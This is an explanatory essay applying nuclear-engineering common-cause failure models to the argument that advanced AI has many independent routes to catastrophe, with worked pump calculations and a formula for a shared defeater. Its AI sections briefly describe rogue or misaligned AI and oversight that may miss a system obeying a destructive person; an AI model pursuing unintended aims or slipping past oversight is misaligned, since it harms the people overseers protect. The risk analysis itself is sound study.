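# Common-cause failure models and the correlation between routes to AI catastrophe

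## Redundancy, shared causes and the claim that AI catastrophe has many routes

Reliability engineers use common-cause failure models to estimate how often a single cause will disable several backup parts at once. The best known are the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, which were developed mainly for nuclear power plants, where safety depends on having several pumps or valves ready to do the same job. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that it could lead to catastrophe in many ways, and that the number of ways makes catastrophe likely. Whether that follows depends on how much the ways have in common, which common-cause failure models can quantify, at least in machinery.

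### Redundancy and its limits

Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, all three fail together once in a billion demands (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). With one demand a day, that would happen about once every 2.7 million years.

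If one in twenty of each pump's failures comes from something that stops all three, such as a bad batch of oil, the plant loses all its cooling at least once in 20,000 demands. That is some 50,000 times more often than the calculation that assumed independent failures, and with daily demands it means a total loss about every 55 years. A fourth pump would improve the independent figure to one in a trillion but leave the one in 20,000 unchanged, because it would use the same oil.

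*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of safety at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, applies the same reasoning to two protective barriers. When the barriers' separate failure probabilities are small, even a comparatively small chance of a shared failure can make up most of the chance of losing both. The study therefore distinguishes redundancy, which only means that more than one element can do the job, from "functional independence". Two protection channels come closer to independence when they rely on different physical signals, technologies or power sources.

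### Dependent and common-cause failure

Two failures are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes positive dependence, where parts fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities, from negative dependence, where they do so less often. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* illustrates negative dependence with two machines that heat or shake each other. While one is down for repair, the other runs in easier conditions and is less likely to break.

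Common-cause failure and cascading failure are both kinds of positive dependence, but engineers distinguish between them. In a cascade, the first part to fail shifts its load onto its neighbours, which then fail in turn, whereas in a common-cause failure a shared cause affects each part directly.

Rausand and Lundteigen observe that after almost five decades of analysis, the field has no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure. A nuclear-industry definition from 2004 covers fault states that exist simultaneously or within a short time and result directly from a shared cause. NASA's 2002 guide extends that period to the length of the mission, and the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 counts only failures that disable the whole system. A definition broad enough for both plants and AI is the failure of two or more components within a critical period because of a single shared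 cause.

Under that wording, the failure of two parts out of six from one cause counts as a common-cause failure even if the system as a whole keeps working. The critical period can also be long. Rausand gives the example of rising humidity in a room full of gas detectors, which makes every detector more likely to fail, though the failures may be far apart in time. A condition that hampers dangerous uses of AI might well work like the humidity, slowly and on only some of them.

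The shared cause has two parts, a root cause and a coupling factor. If two relief valves, which should open when pressure climbs too high, both fail because the same calibration procedure left them with the wrong setting, the root cause is the wrong setting. It explains why each valve failed. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. Here it is the shared calibration procedure, which explains why both valves failed.

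Better calibration makes each valve more reliable and also makes a double failure rarer. Giving the two valves separate procedures and separate crews might leave each valve just as likely to be wrong, but it would make both much less likely to be wrong on the same day. Rausand remarks that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities. These are usually a common design, common software, the same maintenance staff, the same procedures or the same location. Engineers use the term "component group" for a set of redundant components that they treat as vulnerable to the same shared causes.

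### The argument from many routes

A route, in what follows, is one way in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, counted as a separate item on a list. The argument from many routes is *disjunctive*: it has the form "A or B or C", which is true if any one part is true. Any single route is enough for catastrophe. So even if each is unlikely, the argument goes, it is likely that at least one will get there. (A *conjunctive* argument has the opposite form. It lists conditions that must all hold before catastrophe occurs, and every added condition pushes the probability down.)

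Lists of routes to AI catastrophe vary in length. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several. One has four entries: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another has three, which are misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers did not intend), single points of failure and overreliance. A third has only two, decisive and accumulative catastrophe. This variation is awkward for the argument, because its result depends on the number of routes. If each route has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and the routes are independent, two routes give a total of 36% and four give 59%. An analyst who splits one route into two and carelessly assigns the original 20% to both parts raises the total without learning anything about AI. A careful analyst would divide the 20% as well, but the form of the argument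 doesn't require it.

The other weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. A route is *blocked* if it does not lead to catastrophe. A *defeater* is a condition that blocks one or more routes if it holds, and a *common-mode defeater* blocks every route.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) offers good candidates for both kinds. It sorts the ways humanity might survive into four stories. In the "technical plateau" story, scientific barriers keep AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful. In the "cultural plateau" story, humanity bans the research that would make them so. In the "alignment" story, extremely powerful systems arrive, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the "oversight" story, people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

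Either plateau would remove the powerful systems that the routes seem to need, but it is a common-mode defeater only if it falls below the capability that the least demanding route requires. If a terrorist group could do catastrophic damage with a weaker system than a rogue AI would need to seize control, progress might stall at a level that blocks the rogue AI but leaves the terrorists' route open.

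Alignment and oversight are narrower. If alignment means that a system does what its operators intend, it blocks rogue AI but not operators who intend harm. Alignment might also block these operators if it gave the system firm scruples of its own, because the system could then refuse to help them. The oversight that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe looks for systems with destructive goals, so it may miss a system that has none but obeys a destructive person.

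Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a formula for the danger of each of four routes: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. All four formulas include the capability of the AI systems, their access to the outside world and the weakness of safeguards, but only the one for misalignment includes autonomy. On this scheme, a low ceiling on capability is a plausible common-mode defeater, meaning a single condition that would block every route. A rule that keeps AI systems from acting on their own would block misalignment but perhaps leave the other three routes open. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a factor missing from a formula may still be relevant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

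They also decline to add the routes up. They write that the routes are "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent", use an explicit placeholder for the function that would combine them, and give no numbers for the overlap and dependence. A common-cause model would have to supply part of what is missing, but it could not supply all of it, because some of the links they mention are closer to cascades. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and organisational failures may expand the access that AI systems have. In those cases one route helps to open another, with no outside condition acting on both.

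### Two ways to map a plant onto AI risk

The engineers' models apply to AI risk in two ways, and a shared cause has opposite effects in the two. In the *route correspondence*, each route to catastrophe is a component, and blocking a route counts as a component failure. When every route is blocked, the system has "failed", which is the good outcome because there is no catastrophe. In the *safeguard correspondence*, the components are protections against catastrophe, as in a plant, and the disaster is the failure of all of them.

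| | Nuclear plant | Route correspondence | Safeguard correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Pump or valve | Route to catastrophe | Safeguard |
| One component fails | Pump does not start | Something blocks the route | Safeguard does not stop the harm |
| All components fail | Plant loses its protection | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Effect of a shared cause | Raises the danger | Lowers the danger | Raises the danger |

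The safeguard correspondence is the more familiar of the two. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates it with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would be enough to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If each fails exactly when the others do, the chance of joint failure is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Coupling factors are easy to find here too. The cheapest techniques that Dung and Mai examined are all added to the same standard procedure for training AI models, much as the two relief valves shared a calibration procedure.

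Partial overlap between safeguards also changes the estimate, as Grossi (2025) showed in *What are the odds?* with the four survival stories. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the stories as layers of safety, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and they estimate each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

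Grossi accepts the formula but disputes the last of its four numbers, the probability that oversight fails. People will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of AI that must itself be aligned, so this kind of oversight fails when alignment fails. Grossi splits oversight evenly into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, which cuts its chance of success after a failure of alignment from 50% to 25%. The probability of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, up from 6.25%.

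The 50% figures and the even split both come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities one cannot tell apart. Grossi grants that this principle is controversial, so the calculation is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. It still gives some reason to doubt the claim by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that the challenges facing the four stories are structurally independent.

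A technical plateau can cause confusion because it plays two roles. It is a shared cause that blocks many routes to catastrophe together, and it is also a single layer among the safeguards, where the worry is whether the other layers would hold if it failed.

### Six routes at 20% each

Suppose six routes each have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and so an 80% chance of being blocked. If they are independent, the chance that all six are blocked is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 74%. If one condition blocks either all six or none, the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

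Each route has the same probability in both cases, so two people could agree on all six probabilities and still differ by 54 percentage points on the probability of catastrophe. Most real cases presumably lie in between. The total could exceed 74% if the routes were negatively dependent, so that blocking one tended to open another.

Dependence also changes which interventions are worth making. Suppose people permanently close five of the six routes, using a specific remedy for each. If the routes are independent, the risk falls from 74% to 20%. If they stand or fall together, the risk stays at 20%, because the sixth route is open whenever the other five would have been. In that case, making the common-mode defeater more likely to hold would reduce the risk. Raising its chance from 80% to 90% would halve the risk to 10%.

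## How the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models work

The six routes at 20% each were either fully independent or fully tied together. Failures of pumps, valves and generators are usually partly linked, and common-cause models estimate how strongly. Each model divides the probability that a component fails into a part for failures it suffers alone and a part for failures it shares with others. The models differ in how finely they divide the shared part. For pumps in a plant, a shared cause is bad because it removes the protection that backups provide.

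### Where the three models came from

Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer, proposed the beta-factor model in 1975. Until then, analysts had often multiplied the failure probabilities of redundant parts as if the failures were independent, and got implausibly small answers. Fleming's model adds one number, β, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from shared causes. The earlier example with the bad batch of oil used this model with β = 0.05.

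For two pumps, β is enough, because any shared cause disables both. For three or four pumps, the beta-factor model is too crude, because it assumes that every shared cause disables all of them and cannot represent one that disables only two. In the 1980s, Fleming and colleagues added more letters to fix this, which is how the multiple Greek letter model got its name. The letter γ is the probability that a cause hits at least three components, given that it has hit at least two. For a group of four, δ is the probability that it hits all four, given that it has hit at least three.

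Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu introduced the alpha-factor model in 1987 to fix a mismatch between the Greek letters and plant data. The Greek letters describe the failures of one particular component, but plant records list events, such as two of three pumps failing on a certain date. The alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k components, so an analyst can estimate it by counting events, although the counting has its own complications. In *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, which covers a widely used risk-analysis program, Krcal and Bäckström (2014) identify this direct link to test data as the alpha factors' advantage over the Greek letters.

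The alpha-factor model is now one of the most widely adopted, according to O'Connor and Mosleh in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. Shock models, such as the binomial failure rate model, are an alternative that starts from the rate at which outside shocks strike the group. In *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, Pandey reviewed the whole family of common-cause models and preferred one that assigns a separate failure rate to each number of components failing together.

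### Expanding a fault tree

A fault tree starts from a system failure and works down to the component failures that would produce it, joining them with AND and OR. If a system needs only one of its three pumps, it fails when A fails AND B fails AND C fails. Multiplying the three probabilities to get the probability of system failure assumes that the pumps fail independently.

To include shared causes, the analyst replaces "A fails" with four events joined by OR. Either A fails on its own, or A and B fail together, or A and C fail together, or all three fail together. The same replacement for B and C leaves seven different events in the tree: three single failures, three pairs and one triple. The next step is to find the smallest combinations of these events that stop every pump. There are five of them:

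- A, B and C each fail on their own;
- one pair fails together and the remaining pump fails on its own, which can happen in three ways;
- all three fail together.

Rausand's slides distinguish this *implicit* treatment from *explicit* modelling, in which the analyst adds a known shared cause to the tree as a separate event. In the slides' example, two pressure sensors both fail to detect high pressure if solids plug the pipe connection they share, or if someone has calibrated both wrongly. The tree therefore includes each of these causes with its own probability. Rausand recommends implicit modelling for the remaining shared causes, which are too many or too tangled to list. All the models in this section are implicit. A technical plateau in AI is a cause that one can name, so it would be a natural candidate for explicit treatment.

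A group of m components has 2ᵐ − 1 possible events, so three pumps have 7, four have 15 and six have 63. Nobody has enough failure data to estimate 63 probabilities for one kind of pump. The models therefore make a *symmetry assumption*, which is that the probability of an event depends only on how many components it involves, not on which ones. For six pumps, this reduces the 63 unknown probabilities to six.

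For a group of three the symmetric probabilities are:

- Q₁, the probability that one particular pump fails on its own;
- Q₂, the probability that one particular pair fails together and the third pump survives;
- Q₃, the probability that all three fail together.

The word "particular" matters for the arithmetic. Q₂ is the probability for A and B, and there are three such pairs. Pump A belongs to two of the pairs and to the triple, so its total failure probability, Qₜ, is

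Qₜ = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

and the probability that the system loses all three pumps is

Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃.

Each term in the second formula corresponds to one line of the list above. For four pumps, Torabi and Čepin, in *An extension to the Alpha Factor method*, give

Q₁⁴ + 6Q₁²Q₂ + 4Q₁Q₃ + 3Q₂² + Q₄.

The pattern comes from the number of ways to divide a group of four into sets that fail together. There is one way to get four single failures, six ways to get a pair and two singles, four ways to get a triple and a single, three ways to get two pairs, and one way to get a quadruple. Torabi and Čepin generalize this count to a group of any size.

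Both formulas add the probabilities of the combinations as if no two could happen on the same occasion. This is the *rare-event approximation*, which is accurate when each probability is small. The formulas also leave out combinations such as "A and B fail together, and A and C fail together", because analysts usually treat the shared events as mutually exclusive. For the pumps below, including those combinations would change the answer by about three parts in 100,000.

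### What symmetry leaves out

The symmetry assumption makes the models usable, but it's often false. Suppose pumps A and B are in one room and pump C is in another. A flood in the first room will disable A and B, so that pair should have a higher chance of joint failure than A and C. The symmetry assumption gives all three pairs the same chance.

Torabi and Čepin point out the related limit that each component in the standard alpha-factor model can belong to only one component group. A pump may share a manufacturer with one set of components and a maintenance crew with another, and the standard model cannot represent both. Their extension lets a component belong to several groups, and they apply it to the containment spray system of a pressurised water reactor. O'Connor and Mosleh also address this weakness, with an extension that explicitly models coupling factors such as shared maintenance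 or location.

Rausand's statement of the assumption also says that removing some components from the group doesn't change the failure probabilities of the rest. If an operator permanently removes pump C, A is just as likely to fail as before. A cause that would have hit A and C is now recorded as a failure of A alone, and a cause that would have hit all three is recorded as a failure of A and B. The alpha factors therefore depend on the size of the group, so the values for a group of three can't be applied unchanged to a group of two or six.

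### The formulas

Each model uses Qₜ, the total failure probability of one component, plus its own parameters. For a group of three components, the models divide Qₜ as follows.

| | Beta factor | Multiple Greek letter | Alpha factor, staggered tests | Alpha factor, simultaneous tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (one pump alone) | (1 − β)Qₜ | (1 − β)Qₜ | α₁Qₜ | (α₁/αₜ)Qₜ |
| Q₂ (one particular pair) | 0 | ½β(1 − γ)Qₜ | ½α₂Qₜ | (α₂/αₜ)Qₜ |
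| Q₃ (all three) | βQₜ | βγQₜ | α₃Qₜ | (3α₃/αₜ)Qₜ |

In the last column αₜ stands for α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃. The alpha factors themselves always add up to 1.

The Greek letter column is easiest to follow from the bottom. A fraction β of pump A's failures have a shared cause, and a fraction γ of those affect all three pumps, so Q₃ is βγQₜ. The remaining fraction of the shared-cause failures, 1 − γ, affect only two pumps and are split equally between the two pairs that include A.

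For a group of m components, the beta-factor model keeps its two events: Q₁ = (1 − β)Qₜ, Qₘ = βQₜ, and nothing in between. The other two models need C(m − 1, k − 1), the number of ways to choose the k − 1 partners that fail along with a given component. In the alpha-factor model with staggered tests,

Qₖ = αₖQₜ / C(m − 1, k − 1)

and with simultaneous tests,

Qₖ = k αₖQₜ / [αₜ C(m − 1, k − 1)], where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ.

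The multiple Greek letter model has the general form

Qₖ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρₖ(1 − ρₖ₊₁)Qₜ / C(m − 1, k − 1)

where ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = β, ρ₃ = γ, ρ₄ = δ and so on, and the letter after the last one is zero because a cause can't hit more components than there are. Setting γ, δ and all later letters to 1 turns this back into the beta-factor model.

The Greek letters and the alphas carry the same information, so an analyst can convert one set into the other. With staggered tests and three components,

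β = α₂ + α₃ and γ = α₃ / (α₂ + α₃),

and in the other direction α₁ = 1 − β, α₂ = β(1 − γ) and α₃ = βγ. With simultaneous tests the events need weights:

β = (2α₂ + 3α₃) / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃) and γ = 3α₃ / (2α₂ + 3α₃).

### Staggered and simultaneous tests

A formula for pump failures depends on the testing schedule because the schedule affects which failures engineers find. Standby pumps are switched off most of the time, so most of what engineers know about their failures comes from tests.

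In simultaneous testing, staff test all the components in a group in one session. In staggered testing, they test one component at a time at evenly spaced intervals, and if one fails, they test all the others immediately. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) gives emergency diesel generators as an example. American plants stagger their tests so that one generator is always available, and when one is out of action, the rules require a check on the other within 24 hours.

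When a plant tests pumps A, B and C simultaneously, each round checks once for each of the seven possible failure events. When it staggers the tests, the test of A checks for "A alone", "A and B", "A and C" and "all three", and the tests of B and C check for the events that involve those pumps. A full staggered round therefore checks for each single failure once, each pair twice and the triple three times. If a plant's records contain one triple failure in 1,000 rounds, the triple has a probability of about one in 1,000 per demand under simultaneous testing, but only about one in 3,000 under staggered testing, because each staggered round checks for it three times.

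The alpha-factor formulas depend on how the pumps were tested. Suppose there are 10,000 recorded failure events, of which 9,500 involve one pump, 242 involve two and 258 involve three. If they came from simultaneous tests, 9,500 + 484 + 774 = 10,758 pumps failed, and 774 of them, or 7.2%, were part of a triple. If they came from staggered tests, each event began with one scheduled test that found a failure, and 258 of those 10,000 failures, or 2.6%, turned out to be part of a triple. The share of a pump's failure probability that belongs to triples is therefore nearly three times as large with simultaneous tests, although the counts are identical.

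In Degonish's example, this choice doubles an estimate that rests on a single double failure. The 2020 edition of the US common-cause data lists one event, from 2009, in which both generators of a pair failed to start, and Degonish compares it with about 145 failures of a single generator. The estimated probability of a double failure is 0.68% of one generator's failure probability if the tests were staggered and 1.36% if they were simultaneous. The formulas are also easy to misapply. In Degonish's final table, the columns for the simultaneous formula omit its factor of two, so the two parts add up to about 0.00220 instead of 0.00222.

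Records seldom state which kind of test found a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes in its standard plant models that all the data came from staggered tests. If some of the data came from simultaneous tests, this assumption makes shared failures look rarer than they are.

Besides its effect on the records, staggering shortens the time a shared fault goes unnoticed. Suppose the staff test two pumps once a month, both on the 1st. A fault that disables both at a random moment will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. If they move the second pump's test to the 15th, either test will expose the fault, and the average wait falls to about one week. Krcal and Bäckström find that staggering can cut the average probability of a k-component shared failure by up to a factor of k. They warn that an analyst who uses the staggered formula and also simulates the staggered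 calendar counts this reduction twice and gets a figure that is too low.

They also doubt that plants always deserve the full credit even once. A successful test of A rules out "A and B have failed together", but a cautious analyst might move that probability to other events instead of deleting it, reasoning that A is no more reliable than before. A test schedule can also fall between staggered and non-staggered testing. If a plant tests four pumps two at a time, the staggered formula for a group of four may underestimate the risk.

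### Three pumps, worked through

An example system has three identical pumps, any one of which can do the job. Each pump fails with total probability Qₜ = 1.65 × 10⁻³, or about once in 600 demands. The alpha factors are α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.0242 and α₃ = 0.0258, which are generic values averaged over many kinds of equipment. The pumps are tested on a staggered schedule.

If the pumps were independent, the system would fail with probability

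(1.65 × 10⁻³)³ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about once in 220 million demands.

In the alpha-factor model, the first step is to divide Qₜ:

- Q₁ = 0.95 × 1.65 × 10⁻³ = 1.5675 × 10⁻³
- Q₂ = ½ × 0.0242 × 1.65 × 10⁻³ = 2.00 × 10⁻⁵
- Q₃ = 0.0258 × 1.65 × 10⁻³ = 4.26 × 10⁻⁵

As a check, Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃ comes back to 1.65 × 10⁻³. The second step puts these numbers into the system formula:

- three separate failures: Q₁³ = 3.85 × 10⁻⁹
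- a pair and a separate failure: 3Q₁Q₂ = 9.39 × 10⁻⁸
- all three together: Q₃ = 4.26 × 10⁻⁵

The total is 4.27 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 23,000 demands. That is some 9,500 times the figure for independent pumps.

For the multiple Greek letter model, the conversion gives β = 0.0242 + 0.0258 = 0.05 and γ = 0.0258 / 0.05 = 0.516. Then Q₁ is 0.95Qₜ, Q₂ is ½ × 0.05 × 0.484 × Qₜ = 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ and Q₃ is 0.05 × 0.516 × Qₜ = 4.26 × 10⁻⁵. These three values and their total are the same as before because the two models are different notations for the same division of Qₜ.

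The beta-factor model, with the same β = 0.05, uses only two probabilities, Q₁ = 0.95Qₜ = 1.5675 × 10⁻³ and Q₃ = 0.05Qₜ = 8.25 × 10⁻⁵. The system fails with probability Q₁³ + Q₃, which is 8.25 × 10⁻⁵ to three figures, or about once in 12,000 demands.

| Contribution to total loss | Independent pumps | Beta factor | Greek letters or alpha factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate failures | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
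| A pair and a separate failure | none | none | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All three from one cause | none | 8.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ |

The beta-factor figure is nearly double the others because the model assumes that every shared cause disables all three pumps. According to the alpha factors, nearly half of a pump's shared failures involve only one other pump, and those failures alone leave the third pump running.

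If the same alpha factors had come from simultaneous tests, αₜ would be 0.95 + 0.0484 + 0.0774 = 1.0758, and Q₃ would rise to 3 × 0.0258 / 1.0758 × Qₜ = 1.19 × 10⁻⁴. Not knowing the testing schedule therefore leaves Q₃ uncertain by a factor of 2.8, more than the difference between the beta-factor and alpha-factor models.

### Why the shared term swamps the rest

In the alpha-factor calculation, the event "all three fail together" makes up 99.8% of the total. Three separate failures would all have to happen on the same demand, so their probability is a small number cubed. A shared failure requires only one unlikely event, so its probability is Qₜ times a share that is small but much larger than Qₜ × Qₜ.

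For the shared term to be no bigger than the independent figure, α₃ would have to be at most Qₜ², or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which means no more than one triple failure in every 370,000 failure events. No operator will ever see 370,000 failures of one kind of pump, so no plant record could show that shared causes are rare enough to ignore. Analysts have to assume a value for this share, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

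Common-cause failures also reduce the benefit of making each pump more reliable. If the three pumps failed independently, making each one ten times more reliable would make the system 1,000 times more reliable. If a fixed share of each pump's failures has a common cause, the system becomes only about ten times more reliable.

The beta-factor model can make a third pump look far less worthwhile than the alpha-factor model does. With β = 0.05, the beta-factor model gives a pair of pumps a probability of 8.50 × 10⁻⁵ of failing together, and a third pump lowers this by 3%, to 8.25 × 10⁻⁵. Under the alpha-factor model, a plant with only A and B loses both pumps to any cause that would have hit just those two or all three, so the pair's shared term is Q₂ + Q₃ = 6.25 × 10⁻⁵. Separate failures bring the total to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a third pump cuts that by about a third.

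Whether the beta-factor model overstates or understates the danger depends on how many components have to fail. Engineers often call it conservative, meaning that it errs towards caution, which is true when any one of the three pumps is enough but can be false when more are needed. If two of the three must run, losing any two is a system failure, and the formula becomes 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃. The alpha factors then give 1.10 × 10⁻⁴, while the beta-factor model gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ because it assumes that a shared cause never disables exactly two pumps.

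### When failures are not rare

The shared term dominates only when Qₜ is small. If each pump failed once in ten demands, with the same alpha factors, the system would fail with probability 0.0038, less than four times the 0.001 for independent pumps. For the reliable pumps, the ratio was 9,500.

Torabi and Čepin followed this trend to higher component failure probabilities. They computed the failure probability of systems with two, three and four components, with and without common causes, as the failure probability of one component rose towards 1. The two sets of results converged, then crossed when that component's failure probability reached 0.43 for two components, 0.50 for three and 0.54 for four. Above those values, including common causes gave a slightly lower probability of system failure, which Torabi and Čepin attribute to independent failures becoming dominant.

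A cause that makes components fail together, without changing each one's failure probability, cannot make it less likely that all of them fail. A more likely explanation is that the models divide Qₜ by simple addition, which is correct only if a component never fails in two ways at once.

When three components each fail 80% of the time and β = 0.05, the beta-factor model splits the 0.80 into 0.04 for the shared cause and 0.76 for separate failures. If these events are independent, they sometimes coincide, so each component fails with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.76 = 0.77 instead of the intended 0.80. The probability that all three fail is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.76³ = 0.46, below the 0.8³ = 0.51 for independent components.

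The model can be corrected by choosing a separate failure probability, r, that keeps each component's total failure probability at 80%. This requires 0.04 + 0.96r = 0.80, so r = 0.79. All three components then fail with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.79³, or about 0.52, which is slightly above the independent figure, as expected. For pumps that fail once in 600 demands, the correction is negligible and engineers are right to leave it out. It clearly matters for the six routes to AI catastrophe, each of which has an 80% chance of being blocked.

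## The models applied to routes to AI catastrophe

The six routes to AI catastrophe, each with an 80% chance of being blocked, are far outside the range where the plant formulas work. But the correction at the end of the pump calculations still holds and extends to any number of routes. A shared cause lowers the danger from the routes, whereas it raised the danger for the pumps.

### The exact formula

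Let c be the probability that a common-mode defeater holds, for example that AI progress stalls at a level too low for any of the routes. If it holds, there is no catastrophe. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − c, each route may still be blocked for reasons of its own. A vaccine might stop an engineered virus, say, and do nothing about a rogue AI. Let r be the probability that a route is blocked in this separate way. The model treats these separate reasons as independent of one another, so all n routes are blocked separately with probability rⁿ. Adding the two cases gives

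P(all n routes blocked) = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

and catastrophe, which needs only one open route, has the remaining probability, (1 − c)(1 − rⁿ).

People who estimate these things usually have a figure for q, the total probability that a given route is blocked, and none for r. But the same two cases apply to a single route, so q = c + (1 − c)r, which rearranges to

r = (q − c) / (1 − c).

The engineers' parameter comes in through c = βq, because β is the share of the blocking probability that comes from the shared cause.

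If q = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then c is 0.4 and r is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The probability that all six routes are blocked is 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)⁶ = 0.453, so the chance of catastrophe is 55%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured q or β.

| β | c | r | All six blocked | Catastrophe, exact formula | Catastrophe, plant formula |
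|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 28% | 72% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 34% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The risk falls slowly at first. Raising β from 0 to 0.25 lowers it by 8 percentage points, while raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 35. Because q stays at 80%, more blocking by the shared cause means less separate blocking of each route. At low β, these two effects on the risk nearly cancel. By β = 0.5, the chance that all six routes are blocked separately is already so small that its further decline adds little risk, and from there on the chance of catastrophe is close to 1 − c.

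### Where the plant formula breaks

The last column uses the beta-factor model's plant formula, βq + ((1 − β)q)⁶, for the chance that all six routes are blocked. At β = 0.25 this is 0.2 + 0.6⁶ = 0.247, so the chance of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 74% if the routes are independent.

This result is wrong because of the same simple addition that caused the error for components failing 80% of the time. Shared blocking (0.2) and separate blocking (0.6) coincide 12% of the time if they are independent, so each route is blocked only 68% of the time, not 80%. The plant formula in effect raises the danger of every route from 20% to 32% and attributes the increase to the shared cause. For these inputs, the formula's result stays above the independent figure until β reaches about 0.28.

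### Why a small β matters for pumps and hardly matters for routes

With β = 0.05, the loss of three pumps was about 18,000 times as likely under the beta-factor model as under independence. The same β lowers the risk from the six routes by only one or two percentage points.

One reason is the size of q. The shared cause contributes βq to the chance that everything fails and independent failures contribute qⁿ, so the ratio of the first to the second is β/qⁿ⁻¹. For the pumps, q is 0.00165 and n is 3, so the ratio is 0.05/0.00165², or about 18,000. For the routes, it is 0.05/0.8⁵, or about 0.15. When each route is blocked four times in five, it is not unusual for all six to be blocked independently, so a shared cause adds little.

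The other reason is that disaster is a different event in each case. In the pump case, disaster happens when all the pumps fail, and the probability of that can rise by any factor. In the route case, disaster happens unless all the routes are blocked. If each route had only a 1% chance of being blocked, a β of 0.05 would raise the chance that all six are blocked from one in a trillion to one in 2,000, a factor of 500 million. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from practically 100% to 99.95%.

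If any one of several routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total probability is at least that of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all of them, however the routes depend on each other. So with n equally likely routes, dependence can change the total by a factor of n at most. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, use the underlying identity for earthquake damage: the probability that A or B fails is P(A) + P(B) minus the probability that both fail, so dependence can only change the last term.

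*Sensitivity analysis of failure correlation between structures, systems, and components* (Eem, Kwag and colleagues, 2023) compares how correlation affects the chance that two components both fail and the chance that at least one fails. When each component fails 10% of the time, going from independence to complete dependence raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10% and lowers the chance that at least one fails from 19% to 10%.

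They then looked at how an earthquake might cut off a nuclear plant's essential power, which any one of several failures can do. They linked the failures of two components at a time and recalculated the yearly risk for each of the 36 pairs. It fell in 28 cases and rose in 8. Linking the diesel generators to the battery chargers cut the risk by 24%, whereas linking the inverter to the regulating transformer, which do harm only if both fail, raised it by 10%. Even inside a plant, a shared cause raises the risk only where the parts back each other up. The routes to catastrophe are like the generators and battery chargers, because any one of them is enough to cause it.

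A small β regains its force in the safeguard correspondence, where everything has to fail, provided that each protection is reliable on its own.

### The ceiling, and how large c can be

Under the exact formula, the probability of catastrophe can never exceed 1 − c, however many routes there are. With c = 0.4, six routes give 55%, ten give 59% and twenty give 60%. If the routes were independent, ten would give 89% and twenty 99%. This ceiling is the model's most useful answer to the argument from many routes, because someone who accepts a 40% chance of a condition that blocks every route has to accept that adding routes can't push the total above 60%.

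The estimates for single routes in turn limit c. A common-mode defeater blocks every route, so c can't exceed the lowest blocking probability of any route. For example, a person can't consistently give rogue AI a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and also give a 50% chance to a plateau that would block every route, because the plateau leaves rogue AI at most a 50% chance. Putting those estimates into the formula makes r negative.

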